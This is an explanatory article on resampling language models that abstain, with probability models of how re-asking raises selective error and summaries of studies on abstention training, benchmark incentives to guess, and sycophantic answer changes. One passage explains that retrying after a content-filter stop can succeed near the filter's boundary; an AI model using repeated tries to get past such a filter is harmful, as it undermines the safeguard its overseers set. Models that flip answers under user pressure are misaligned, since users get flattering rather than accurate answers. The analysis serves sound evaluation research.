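# Resampling an uncertain AI model until it answers

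## What it means for a model to abstain and to be asked again

A large language model is a program that produces a response to a piece of text, called the prompt. When the prompt is a factual question, the response is usually an answer, but sometimes it is a statement that the model does not know. If the user sends the same question again, the response can be different. For example, the first response may be "I don't know" and the second a date with no sign of doubt, and the user can keep the date and disregard the earlier response.

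A draw is one response sampled from a model for a given prompt. Re-asking means making another draw, with the same prompt word for word in a fresh context, after the model gives no answer or gives one with stated doubt. A follow-up such as "are you sure?" changes the prompt, because the earlier response stays in the text the model works from, so the new response comes from a different distribution.

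### Why one prompt gives many responses

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token at random. The process then repeats with the longer text. An early pick can determine much of what follows. A response that opens with "I don't" will most likely go on to admit ignorance, while one that opens with "She was born on" has to continue with a date, whether or not the training data contained the right one.

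A setting named temperature controls how random the picks are. The software divides every score by the temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the outcomes to sum to one. Suppose only two openings are possible, one that leads to "I don't know", with a score of 2, and one that leads to a date, with a score of 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, at 2 they are 62% and 38%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring opening approaches 100%. So at temperature 1 about one draw in four produces a date, although the model gains no information between draws.

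A model can give very different answers when asked the same question again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these dates would have had no reason to suspect that the model had also given two others.

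A model's answers may vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting that should prevent this. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) put eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five models ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some sets, accuracy differed by as much as 15% between the best and worst runs. GPT-4o answered 88 of 100 college mathematics questions correctly at least once, but only 44 correctly every time. The researchers suspect that the variation comes from shortcuts providers use to serve many customers quickly, such as processing several requests in one batch. The variation vanished when they ran a small model on their own hardware without those shortcuts, but they could only speculate about the cause in the commercial models. All five models are now obsolete, so the 15% figure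 doesn't describe current ones, but a second request at temperature zero may still return a different answer.

### Abstention, refusal and hedge

A model asked for a retired schoolteacher's date of birth might abstain, refuse or hedge. "I don't know when she was born" is an abstention, because it gives no answer and the stated reason is lack of knowledge. "I can't share personal details about private individuals" is a refusal. A rule or filter blocks the answer, and without it the model might have given the right date. "Probably 12 March 1951, but I'm not certain" is a hedge, an answer with stated doubt.

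Researchers often put all of these under one name. Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits* (2025), a survey of the field, define abstention as any refusal to answer, whether the cause is an unanswerable question, low confidence or possible harm. They also count mixed responses, of the kind "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be...", as partial abstention. That suits a survey of every way in which a system can hold back. It is too coarse for judging re-asking, because the reason for holding back affects what another draw is worth. If a filter blocked a harmless request by mistake, a second draw may let through an answer that was good all along. If the model lacks the fact, a second draw cannot supply it, and any date that then appears is a guess. (Some abstentions are flukes, on questions that the model would usually get right. Telling these apart from the rest is a problem of its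 own.)

### Coverage, selective error and the price of a wrong answer

Scoring a model that may abstain takes two measures, coverage and selective error. Coverage is the share of questions that end with an answer. Selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong, which Varshney and Baral (2023) call risk in *Post-Abstention*. Suppose a cautious model faces ten questions, gets six right and two wrong, and abstains on two. Its coverage is 80% and its selective error is two in eight, or 25%. A bolder model gives the same eight answers and guesses on the other two, getting one right and one wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective error is 30%.

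Whether answering is better than abstaining depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1+L). With no penalty (L = 0), the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. The threshold is 50% when a wrong answer cancels one right answer (L = 1), 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9.

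The ten questions illustrate the rule. With no penalty, the bold model wins by seven points to six. At L = 1, the models tie at four points each because one of the bold model's two extra guesses was right and the other wrong. At L = 3, the cautious model scores 0 and the bold one −2. The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p, and the right L depends on how someone will use the answer. A wrong year does little harm in a pub quiz but does much more in a court filing. Anyone considering re-asking should choose L first.

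### Why models guess

Models guess a lot, even though abstaining is often the better policy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace this habit to two stages of a model's development in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026).

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves, for a simplified setting, that the rate of false answers after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors.

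Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the authors argue that the way developers score models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, which sets L to zero, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. The authors reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so a change that makes a model more willing to abstain can seem to make it worse.

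Their figures on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how large the distortion can be. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 56.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 78.9% |
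| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 77.9% |

When both models see only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The bottom row is more relevant to re-asking. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, its coverage rose by about 62 percentage points. Fewer than 6 of those points were additional right answers, and the other 56 were additional errors, so the model had mostly abstained on questions it could not answer. Because the instruction changed, this result does not measure the effect of drawing a second answer to the same prompt, but it gives some idea of how a model might answer if it did not abstain.

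Kalai and colleagues also tried a second draw for the opposite purpose, to make models abstain more. They drew two responses to each question, had the same model judge whether they agreed, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if they did not. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The model would therefore score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

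The paper shows that common scoring methods reward guessing. It does not measure how much of any given model's guessing comes from that incentive, which is harder to determine. The paper proposes that benchmarks state the penalty for errors in the prompt, but acknowledges the drawback that real users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers.

### How much current models differ

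Models differ widely in how often they guess, even though their developers compete on many of the same leaderboards. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a "hallucination rate" of 4% at high reasoning effort. The rate is 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

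The 59% is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions not attempted. So when Astra did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and a partial answer or none the other 41%. This rate differs from selective error, which is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The cautious model from the ten-question example has a hallucination rate of 50% (two wrong answers out of four responses that were not correct) and a selective error of 25% (two wrong answers out of eight answers).

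The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Leaving partial answers aside, a hypothetical model that gets 75% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59% is wrong on about 15% of all questions, and its selective error is about 16%. A second model that gets 20% right and has a hallucination rate of 8% is wrong on only 6% of all questions, but its selective error is 24% because it has so few right answers. This matters in practice because one of the lowest hallucination rates on the test, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

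A model can have a low rate without being ignorant, though. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked the same model first on AA-Omniscience in October, at high effort. Rates also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test with different questions, so the later 59% does not show that the trend has reversed.

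Users will be most tempted to re-ask cautious models. When Argon doesn't answer a question correctly, it almost always abstains, so its users will see many abstentions. Argon's 4% score doesn't apply when a user re-asks it until it gives a date.

### Where re-asking happens

The most familiar example of re-asking is the regenerate button in many chat programs, which discards the last response and generates another from the same text. A user who presses it after "I don't know" is re-asking, probably without giving it much thought.

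Software can also resample a model until it answers, out of the user's view. A program that needs a date in a fixed format will typically check the response and call the model again if the check fails. "I don't know" fails the check just as a garbled date does, and the program treats both as errors. If it stores only the response that passed, it keeps no record of the abstention.

Labelling is similar. Suppose a company has a model sort 10,000 complaints into five categories, none of which is "cannot tell from this text", so the script re-prompts the model until it returns a valid category. Researchers who have models fill in questionnaires must also choose whether to re-prompt when a model declines to pick a number from one to five. Surveys of people normally report how many respondents said "don't know". A study that re-prompts until it has a number loses that count, which may be its most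 interesting result.

Some tools separate a refusal from an admission of ignorance. One is Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents Inspect's general-purpose agent, a loop in which a model uses tools until it submits an answer. The retry_refusals option sets how many times the agent may retry, which it does only when the model's output has the stop reason "content_filter". Retrying can work because a request may lie close to the filter's decision boundary. An ordinary "I don't know" doesn't have that stop reason, so it triggers no retry. A different option, attempts, lets the model continue after the task's scorer marks a submission wrong. Here the scorer is a verifier, meaning a check that accepts or rejects the output.

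One of the agent's defaults comes closer to pushing a model past an abstention. If the model stops using tools without submitting anything, the agent sends it a message to proceed using its "best judgement" and to submit if it believes the task is complete. UK AISI intends this for models that forget to submit, but a model that has just written that it cannot work out the answer will get the same message. The message pressures the model to answer, as re-asking does, though it isn't strictly re-asking because the conversation continues.

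Varshney and Baral treat re-attempting as a task in its own right, in which a system returns to the questions it abstained on to raise coverage without giving up much accuracy. In their illustration, a system that answers every question is 70% accurate. When it can abstain, it answers 71% of the questions at 85% accuracy, and a re-attempt then raises coverage to 80%. Their version is stricter than a retry loop because the system may abstain again on the re-attempt. Lowering the confidence a system needs before it answers also raises coverage, so a re-attempt counts as an improvement only if it makes fewer errors than the original system would at the same coverage.

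Whoever runs the system can make that comparison, because they can count the abstentions. But someone who uses the labelled complaints, or reads the date in a summary, sees only one answer and cannot tell whether it came on the first draw or the ninth. This leaves open whether re-asking makes answers wrong more often, and whether it misleads the people who see only the final answer.

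## How re-asking changes the error rate

A simple probability model shows how re-asking can raise the share of wrong answers across a set of questions without making the answer to any one question less reliable.

### One question, asked repeatedly

Suppose that every draw for a given question has a chance c of giving a correct answer, w of giving a wrong answer and a of being an abstention. The three add up to 1. Suppose also that the draws are independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the chances for the next. The user re-asks after each abstention and keeps the first answer that appears. (For a user who also re-asks after hedges, a includes the hedges.)

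An answer arrives on draw t only if the first t − 1 draws are all abstentions, which has probability aᵗ⁻¹. The chance of keeping a wrong answer from draw t is therefore aᵗ⁻¹w, and the chance of keeping any answer from draw t is aᵗ⁻¹(c + w). Dividing the one by the other gives the chance that an answer from draw t is wrong:

e = w / (c + w)

The factor aᵗ⁻¹ cancels, so e is the same for every t. If c and w are both 0.1 and a is 0.8, an answer is wrong half the time, whether it comes on the first draw or the ninth.

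More draws do raise the chance of getting an answer at all. A single draw gives an answer with probability s = c + w = 1 − a. The first k draws are all abstentions with probability aᵏ, so the user gets an answer within k draws with probability 1 − aᵏ. For the question above, that is 20% after one draw, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

Research on repeated sampling uses nearly the same formula. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the chance of solving problem i within k attempts as 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, where pᵢ is the chance of success on one attempt. In that setting, a perfect check rejects every wrong attempt and sampling continues. Someone who re-asks after "I don't know" has no such check, so they stop at the first answer, whether it is right or wrong.

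So re-asking doesn't make the answer less accurate. The model would have been wrong half the time if it had answered at first, and its abstention kept the user from seeing that answer.

### A hundred questions

In an invented example with 100 questions, 70 are easy and 30 are hard. The model answers the easy questions 95% of the time, and 2% of those answers are wrong. It answers the hard questions 20% of the time, and 50% of those answers are wrong.

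On the first draw, the model answers an average of 66.5 easy questions and 6 hard ones. About 1.3 of the easy answers and 3 of the hard ones are wrong, so the selective error is 4.3 out of 72.5, or 6.0%. After that, few easy questions remain unanswered, and most new answers are to hard ones.

| Draws allowed | Easy questions answered | Hard questions answered | Right answers | Wrong answers | Selective error |
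|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 | 6.0 | 68.2 | 4.3 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 69.8 | 10.8 | 73.8 | 6.8 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 70.0 | 20.2 | 78.7 | 11.5 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 70.0 | 26.8 | 82.0 | 14.8 | 15.3% |
| No limit | 70.0 | 30.0 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 16.4% |

The selective error nearly triples because the share of answers that come from hard questions rises from 8% after one draw to 30% in the end. Meanwhile, e stays at 2% for every easy question and 50% for every hard one.

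When only the mix of answered questions has changed, the first-draw answers are still 94% right, and anyone who can identify them can return to a selective error of 6.0% by dropping the rest. Dropping the hard questions wouldn't undo the damage if re-asking had raised e itself, because the model would then do worse on the same question than it did before.

### The general formula

For any set of questions, the expected number of answers after k draws is the sum of 1 − aᵢᵏ over the questions, and each answer is wrong with chance eᵢ. Dividing expected wrong answers by expected answers gives

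selective error at k draws = Σ(1 − aᵢᵏ)eᵢ / Σ(1 − aᵢᵏ)

The selective error after k draws is a weighted mean of the eᵢ, where each question's weight is its chance of having an answer by draw k. At one draw the weight is sᵢ, so the questions the model is most likely to answer count most. As k grows, every weight approaches 1 (if every sᵢ is above zero), and the selective error approaches the unweighted mean of the eᵢ.

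The gap between those two means follows from the definition of covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together: Cov(e, s) = mean(es) − mean(e) × mean(s). The selective error at one draw is mean(es)/mean(s), which equals mean(e) + Cov(e, s)/mean(s). With unlimited draws it is mean(e). The change is therefore

−Cov(e, s) / mean(s)

In the example, mean(s) is 0.725, mean(e) is 0.164 and the covariance is −0.0756. Re-asking therefore raises the error rate by 0.0756/0.725, or 10.4 percentage points, from 6.0% to 16.4%.

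The selective error rises when the covariance is negative, meaning that the model tends to get wrong the questions it seldom answers. It stays level when the covariance is zero, for instance because the model abstains at random or because e is the same for every question. General caution doesn't affect the size of the change. Halving every s would halve both the covariance and mean(s), so the change would stay the same, though the user would need more draws to get an answer.

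When the covariance is positive, re-asking lowers the selective error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model always answers 50 questions about popular misconceptions and gets 40% of them wrong. It answers another 50 questions only half the time and gets 10% of those answers wrong. Its selective error is 30% with one draw per question and 25% if it is re-asked until it answers every question. The expected number of wrong answers still rises from 22.5 to 25, because re-asking adds answers, some of them wrong, and never removes any.

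The covariance compares only the first draw with the limit. If e falls steadily as s rises, every extra draw raises the selective error. If the pattern is less regular, the selective error can overshoot its limit. For example, if the model is most often wrong on questions it answers occasionally, the selective error may rise for several draws, then fall as the model gets to questions it hardly ever answers on any one draw.

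Survey researchers use another form of this formula. People differ in how likely they are to respond to a survey, and the survey's average is biased if that likelihood is correlated with what the survey measures. Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, gives the bias as the correlation between the two, times their standard deviations, divided by the mean likelihood of responding. A correlation times both standard deviations is a covariance, so this is Cov(e, s)/mean(s), with answering in place of responding.

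People can disagree about whether re-asking helps because they use the model for different purposes. In the example, the first-draw error rate of 6.0% is 10.4 points lower than it would be if the model answered everything. Re-asking removes this bias, which is useful to a researcher who wants to measure what the model knows. But for someone who relies on the answers, the lower error rate is the whole benefit of letting the model abstain.

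### The attempt number as evidence

The same example looks different when the answers are sorted by attempt number, the draw on which each one arrived.

| Attempt number | Answers | Share from hard questions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5 | 8% | 6% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 59% | 30% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 96% | 48% |
| 4 | 3.1 | over 99% | 50% |

Answers from the third attempt are wrong eight times as often as answers from the first, even though e is the same on every attempt at a particular question. The user doesn't know whether the question is easy or hard for the model, but each abstention is evidence that it is hard. The model abstains 80% of the time on a hard question and 5% of the time on an easy one, so each abstention multiplies the odds that the question is hard by 16. The user's estimate of e should therefore go up with each abstention.

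In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) build a similar model for the case where an AI rewrites a program until it passes a set of tests. Tasks are easy or hard, and each rejected draw makes it more likely that the task is hard. With their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that a task is hard starts at 42% and, by their formula, rises to 83% after one rejection. They find that wrong programs pass the tests more often at later attempts, which they call surprising at first because each attempt is sampled independently. They explain that the easy tasks are soon solved, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

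A reader who sees only the answer doesn't have this evidence. In the invented example, up to five draws per question give the reader about 90 answers, of which 12.7% are wrong. If the reader also had the attempt numbers, they could separate the 72.5 answers that are wrong 6% of the time from the 17.7 that are wrong 40% of the time.

The overall selective error can also make re-asking look better than it is. The second draw raises it only from 6.0% to 8.4%, but 30% of the answers it adds are wrong. At a penalty of L = 3, the threshold for answering is 75%, and the added answers are right only 70% of the time, so even one round of re-asking loses points.

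How well the attempt number predicts errors depends on how e and s vary across questions. If e were the same for every question, late answers would be as accurate as early ones. In the misconceptions example, late answers are more accurate, with an error rate of 10% from the second draw on, compared with 30% on the first. The attempt number adds no information for someone who already knows how well the model does on that exact question.

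Survey organisations routinely keep records of this kind. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes research that uses call records to study "converted" respondents, people who took part after first refusing, and to test whether they resemble those who never respond. It also warns that extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may increase the bias of some estimates. It cites a study of two American household surveys in which Fricker and Tourangeau found that, for some variables, data quality fell as the probability of nonresponse rose. The parallel with resampling a model is loose, since people also refuse because they are busy or distrustful.

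### Which sign the covariance usually has

The evidence points to a negative covariance for most models, meaning that they abstain mostly on questions they would probably get wrong. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained small models on logic puzzles with a penalty for wrong answers. With moderate penalties, the trained models abstained on roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. This split is close to the one in the invented example, but the training was meant to produce it. Re-asking these models did make wrong answers more common.

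A more direct check is to make a model answer questions it had abstained on. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) does this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that answers questions from documents it has retrieved. The model was right on 53.8% of the questions it chose to answer and 10.9% of those it had abstained on. Forcing an answer differs from resampling and may itself lower accuracy, so the 10.9% is only a rough guide to what re-asking would give. But the gap seems too wide for forcing alone to explain.

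*No Answer Needed* (2025) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity before it writes anything that predicts whether its answer will be right. Questions that led to "I don't know" lay further towards the end that predicts a wrong answer than questions the model answered incorrectly. This fits a negative covariance, but it describes the model's internal state, and the error rate of the answers the model would have given remains unmeasured.

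None of this determines how large the effect is for a particular model and task. Anyone with a sample of questions and their correct answers can measure it by re-asking the questions and comparing the error rates of first, second and later attempts.

### When draws are not independent

The result that e is the same at every attempt assumes that the draws are independent. Independence requires a fresh context for each attempt, but that may not be enough, because the draws might still share a hidden condition, such as a document that a search tool returned or the model version that the provider assigned to the session.

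Suppose, in another invented case, that a search tool finds a good page in half of all sessions and a poor one in the other half, and that every re-ask in a session uses the same page. With the good page, the model answers 90% of the time and 10% of its answers are wrong. With the poor page, it answers 10% of the time and 60% of its answers are wrong. For this one question, an answer is wrong 15% of the time if it first comes on the first draw, 35% if on the second and 55% if on the third. Each abstention is now evidence about the session as well as the question. The remedy also changes to running the search again, because a new session has an even chance of finding the good page.

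*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured how much the correctness of repeated attempts at a mathematics problem depends on the session. It used records of a small Llama model attempting 500 problems 256 times each, in each of five sessions. On the paper's scale, 0 means that attempts at one problem are independent, and 1 means that a session gets a given problem either right every time or wrong every time. The result was 0.0007, so independence is a very good approximation for one model at fixed settings. The study didn't look at abstentions or at commercial services, where users cannot see what changes between requests.

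Success rates varied widely between problems. The same measure, applied to this variation, was about 0.4 on these records and between 0.41 and 0.61 on records from two larger Llama models. These values are much of the way to the extreme where every problem is either always or never solved, so the mix of questions has a lot of room to change.

Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey sampling, in which n draws on each question give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent draws, where ρ is the correlation among draws on the same question. With ρ at 0.47, this value never exceeds about 2.1, however large n becomes. Ten thousand draws on each question therefore improve an estimate of selective error little more than two or three would, and labelling more questions is a better use of the effort.

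### Questions the model never answers

For some questions s is zero, so the model abstains on every draw, e is undefined, and a program that re-asks until it gets an answer will never stop. Such questions limit coverage but don't affect the selective error, because they never contribute an answer. The covariance formula still holds if the means cover only the questions with s above zero. Adding ten questions with s equal to zero to the invented example would cap coverage at 100 out of 110, or 91%, and leave the selective error with unlimited re-asking at 16.4%.

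In the usual theory of selective prediction, a question that leads to an abstention once will do so every time. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a selector decides from the question whether the system answers, typically by comparing an uncertainty score with a threshold. If the score is fixed, the decision is too, so re-asking can work only when the decision is partly random.

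Questions with s just above zero are almost as unlikely to get an answer. If the model answers once in a hundred draws, ten draws give about a 10% chance of an answer. Averages therefore overstate how much re-asking helps. In the invented example, a draw gives an answer 72.5% of the time on average. If that rate applied to every question, five draws would give a coverage of 99.8%, but coverage is actually 90.2% because the abstentions are concentrated on the hard questions. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the same pattern in repeated attempts at solving problems. The chance of still having no solution to a given problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the failure rate across a benchmark can shrink much more slowly because a few problems have success rates close to zero. Few users will draw often enough to reach the results in the "no limit"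 row of the table.

Some abstentions that persist on re-asking have little to do with whether the model can work out the answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. When the prompt also offered "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it about 35% of the time. These abstentions persisted when the researchers resampled and changed little with temperature, so re-asking with the same prompt would have gained little. When the researchers removed the option, the models got about 66% of those questions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

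The answers recovered by removing the "Unknown" option were still wrong much more often than the rest. When the models could answer "Unknown", about 9% of their other answers were wrong, calculated from the reported averages. On the questions they had left as "Unknown", about 34% of their answers were wrong once that option was removed.

### Added pressure and changed prompts

Changing the prompt, for example by removing an option, changes c, w and a, and can change e too. The hard question from the start had c and w at 0.1 and a at 0.8. Suppose the user adds "just give me your best guess", which turns three quarters of the abstentions into guesses, and one guess in ten is right. Then c rises to 0.16, w rises to 0.64, and e rises from 50% to 80%. Re-asking with the original prompt would have left e at 50%.

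The same may have happened with GPT-5-mini, whose additional answers were mostly wrong when the prompt told it to guess. But the totals can't show how much of this came from newly answered, harder questions and how much from worse answers to questions it might have answered anyway.

Most experiments on pressure start from an answer rather than an abstention, so they show only indirectly what pressure does after "I don't know". *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tests the parts of a follow-up message separately, using 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had got wrong twice in a row. Asking again in the same conversation, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. The questions were chosen for their very high e, so the three-outcome model predicts that plain re-asking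 would fail.

His other messages did change e. When he told the model "I think that's wrong" without suggesting an alternative, it abandoned some correct answers and fixed almost none of the wrong ones. When he suggested a plausible wrong answer, the model often adopted it. If a model says "I don't know", the user asks "wasn't it 1951?", and the model then answers 1951, it may only be repeating the user's guess.

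How often re-asking changes a model's answer varies a lot between studies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4–11% of answers, while false claims from the user changed 15–34%. The tasks and models differ, so the lower figures don't prove that models have become less likely to change their answers.

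Pressure can also make answers more accurate. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, on questions with a definite answer, one model reworked the problem when challenged and corrected itself, while another switched its answer without recomputing it. The same message could therefore lower e for one model and raise it for another. To find out which, a tester has to ask the model the same questions many times under both prompts and compare e for each question, because the overall error rate also changes when the model answers a different set of questions.

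## What happened when researchers re-asked abstaining models

Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models to abstain on logic puzzles, then tested the effect of re-asking them. In a procedure they call self-cascading, they gave the same model the same problem until it answered or reached a fixed number of draws. Because neither the prompt nor the model changes, the experiment is a fair test of the three-outcome model. On the puzzles, re-asking produced many more right answers but also nearly doubled the selective error.

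### How the models learned to abstain

During training, a model gained 1 point for a right answer, lost L points for a wrong one, and got 0 for the exact phrase "I don't know". The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, with L set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. A response that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens received an extra penalty.

The researchers trained the models because asking for caution had achieved little. In an earlier test, they gave 11 large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,273 medical questions with "I don't know" as an option. No model ever chose it, whatever penalty the prompt set for a wrong answer. Those models are now obsolete, and some current ones abstain often.

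The puzzles, known as Knights and Knaves, describe an island where each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies. The model has to work out who is which from their statements. A puzzle with five to seven inhabitants has between 32 and 128 possible solutions, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time at best.

The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copy trained at a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. Re-asking had the largest effect on the copy trained at a penalty of 1.

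### Re-asking on the puzzles

Allowing up to 64 draws instead of one raised the share of puzzles the penalty-1 model solved from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. The paper doesn't report the share of wrong or malformed responses, but subtracting from 100% gives 3% with one draw and 7% with up to 64. The table also shows results for the always-answering model and for majority voting, which takes many draws on every puzzle and keeps the most common response.

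| Model and method | Right | Wrong or malformed | No answer | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 1, one draw | 77.5% | 3% | 19.5% | 3.7% |
| Penalty 1, re-asked, up to 64 draws | 92.5% | 7% | 0.5% | 7.0% |
| Penalty 1, majority of 64 draws | 79.5% | about 1.5% | 19% | about 2% |
| No penalty, one draw | 85% | 14.5% | near 0% | about 15% |
| No penalty, majority of 64 draws | 88% | 12% | near 0% | about 12% |

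Re-asking turned abstentions into answers on 19% of the puzzles. These added answers were right on 15% of the puzzles and wrong on 4%, which makes them 79% accurate, compared with about 96% for first-draw answers. The authors link the limited growth in errors to the models' high accuracy when they do answer, which they put at 95–99%, but that range describes first-draw answers.

Whether re-asking is worthwhile depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Re-asking gains 15 points and loses 4L points per 100 puzzles, so it is 11 points ahead at L = 1, breaks even at L = 3.75, and is 21 points behind at L = 9.

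The re-asked model does better than the always-answering model at any penalty. Both answer nearly every puzzle, but the re-asked model makes fewer than half as many errors. It overtakes the always-answering model's 85% with only four permitted draws. If every puzzle needs an answer, training a model to abstain and then re-asking it works better than training it always to answer.

Re-asking also solved more puzzles than majority voting. With the penalty-1 model, voting barely reduced abstentions, because when a model usually abstains on a puzzle, most of its votes are abstentions. Voting did make the answers more reliable, with a selective error of about 2%. Above a penalty threshold somewhere between 2 and 3, that reliability outweighs the extra answers from re-asking.

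### Why a second draw could help

A logic puzzle's prompt contains everything needed to solve it, so resampling can help even though it can't supply missing facts. Each sample is a new attempt at the reasoning, and one attempt getting stuck is weak evidence that the next will.

The models' text fits this explanation. Of the 44 abstentions the researchers sorted by stated reason, 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". Another 23% called the problem too hard, and 14% reported a contradiction or some other dead end. In one case, the penalty-10 model followed the same reasoning as a successful solution but gave up one step before the end. The reasons were similar whether the abstention avoided an error or gave up on a puzzle that a bolder model usually solved, so a user couldn't have identified the promising cases from the wording.

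Training also changed the answers the model gave. On one hard puzzle with five inhabitants, the always-answering model was right on 40.6% of draws and wrong on 48.4%, so more than half of its answers were wrong. The penalty-1 model abstained on 70.3% of draws and was wrong on 7.8%, which leaves at most 21.9% for right answers. At least 26% of its answers were therefore wrong, and the share is close to that if few responses were malformed. The model seems to have learned to abandon many attempts that would have ended in a wrong answer. If it abandons bad attempts more often than good ones, its remaining answers are more likely to be right than those of a model that always answers.

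The authors chose this puzzle as an illustration, so the size of the improvement may be unusual. Re-asking can also fail. The penalty-5 model abstained on this puzzle in every attempt, so someone who re-asked it would have paid for each attempt without getting an answer.

### A smaller gain in mathematics

The researchers repeated the experiment with the somewhat larger Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 competition problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard benchmark. With one draw, the penalty-1 model got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong and abstained on 6.1%. Re-asking, with up to 16 draws, raised right answers to 90.3%. The text doesn't show how many of the other 9.7% were wrong answers and how many were abstentions.

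The earlier figures set limits on that split. If re-asking had turned every abstention into an answer, it would have added right answers on 2.7% of the problems and wrong answers on 3.4%, so more than half of the added answers would have been wrong. The selective error would have risen from 6.7% to 9.7%. If re-asking had added no wrong answers, the selective error would have been about 6.5%. Even in the worse case, re-asking would have produced fewer errors than the always-answering model, which was wrong on 11.4% of the problems.

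Majority voting was more accurate than re-asking on these problems. With a vote of 16 draws, the always-answering model got 91.1% right and 8.9% wrong. But voting needs all 16 draws for every problem, while re-asking needs fewer than two on average because about 94% of problems get an answer on the first draw. A vote of four draws got 90.2% right, about the same as re-asking, but used at least twice as many draws.

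Depending on the model, between 10% and 21% of the answers automatically marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation, so the true error rates are somewhat lower. The researchers also used scores on these same problems to choose which version of each model to report, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

### Were the abstentions on the right problems?

The penalty-1 model tended to abstain on harder problems rather than at random. Mohamadi and colleagues took the 154 mathematics problems on which it abstained in at least half of its 16 draws. The always-answering model got 33.6% of these right, compared with 88.5% on the whole set.

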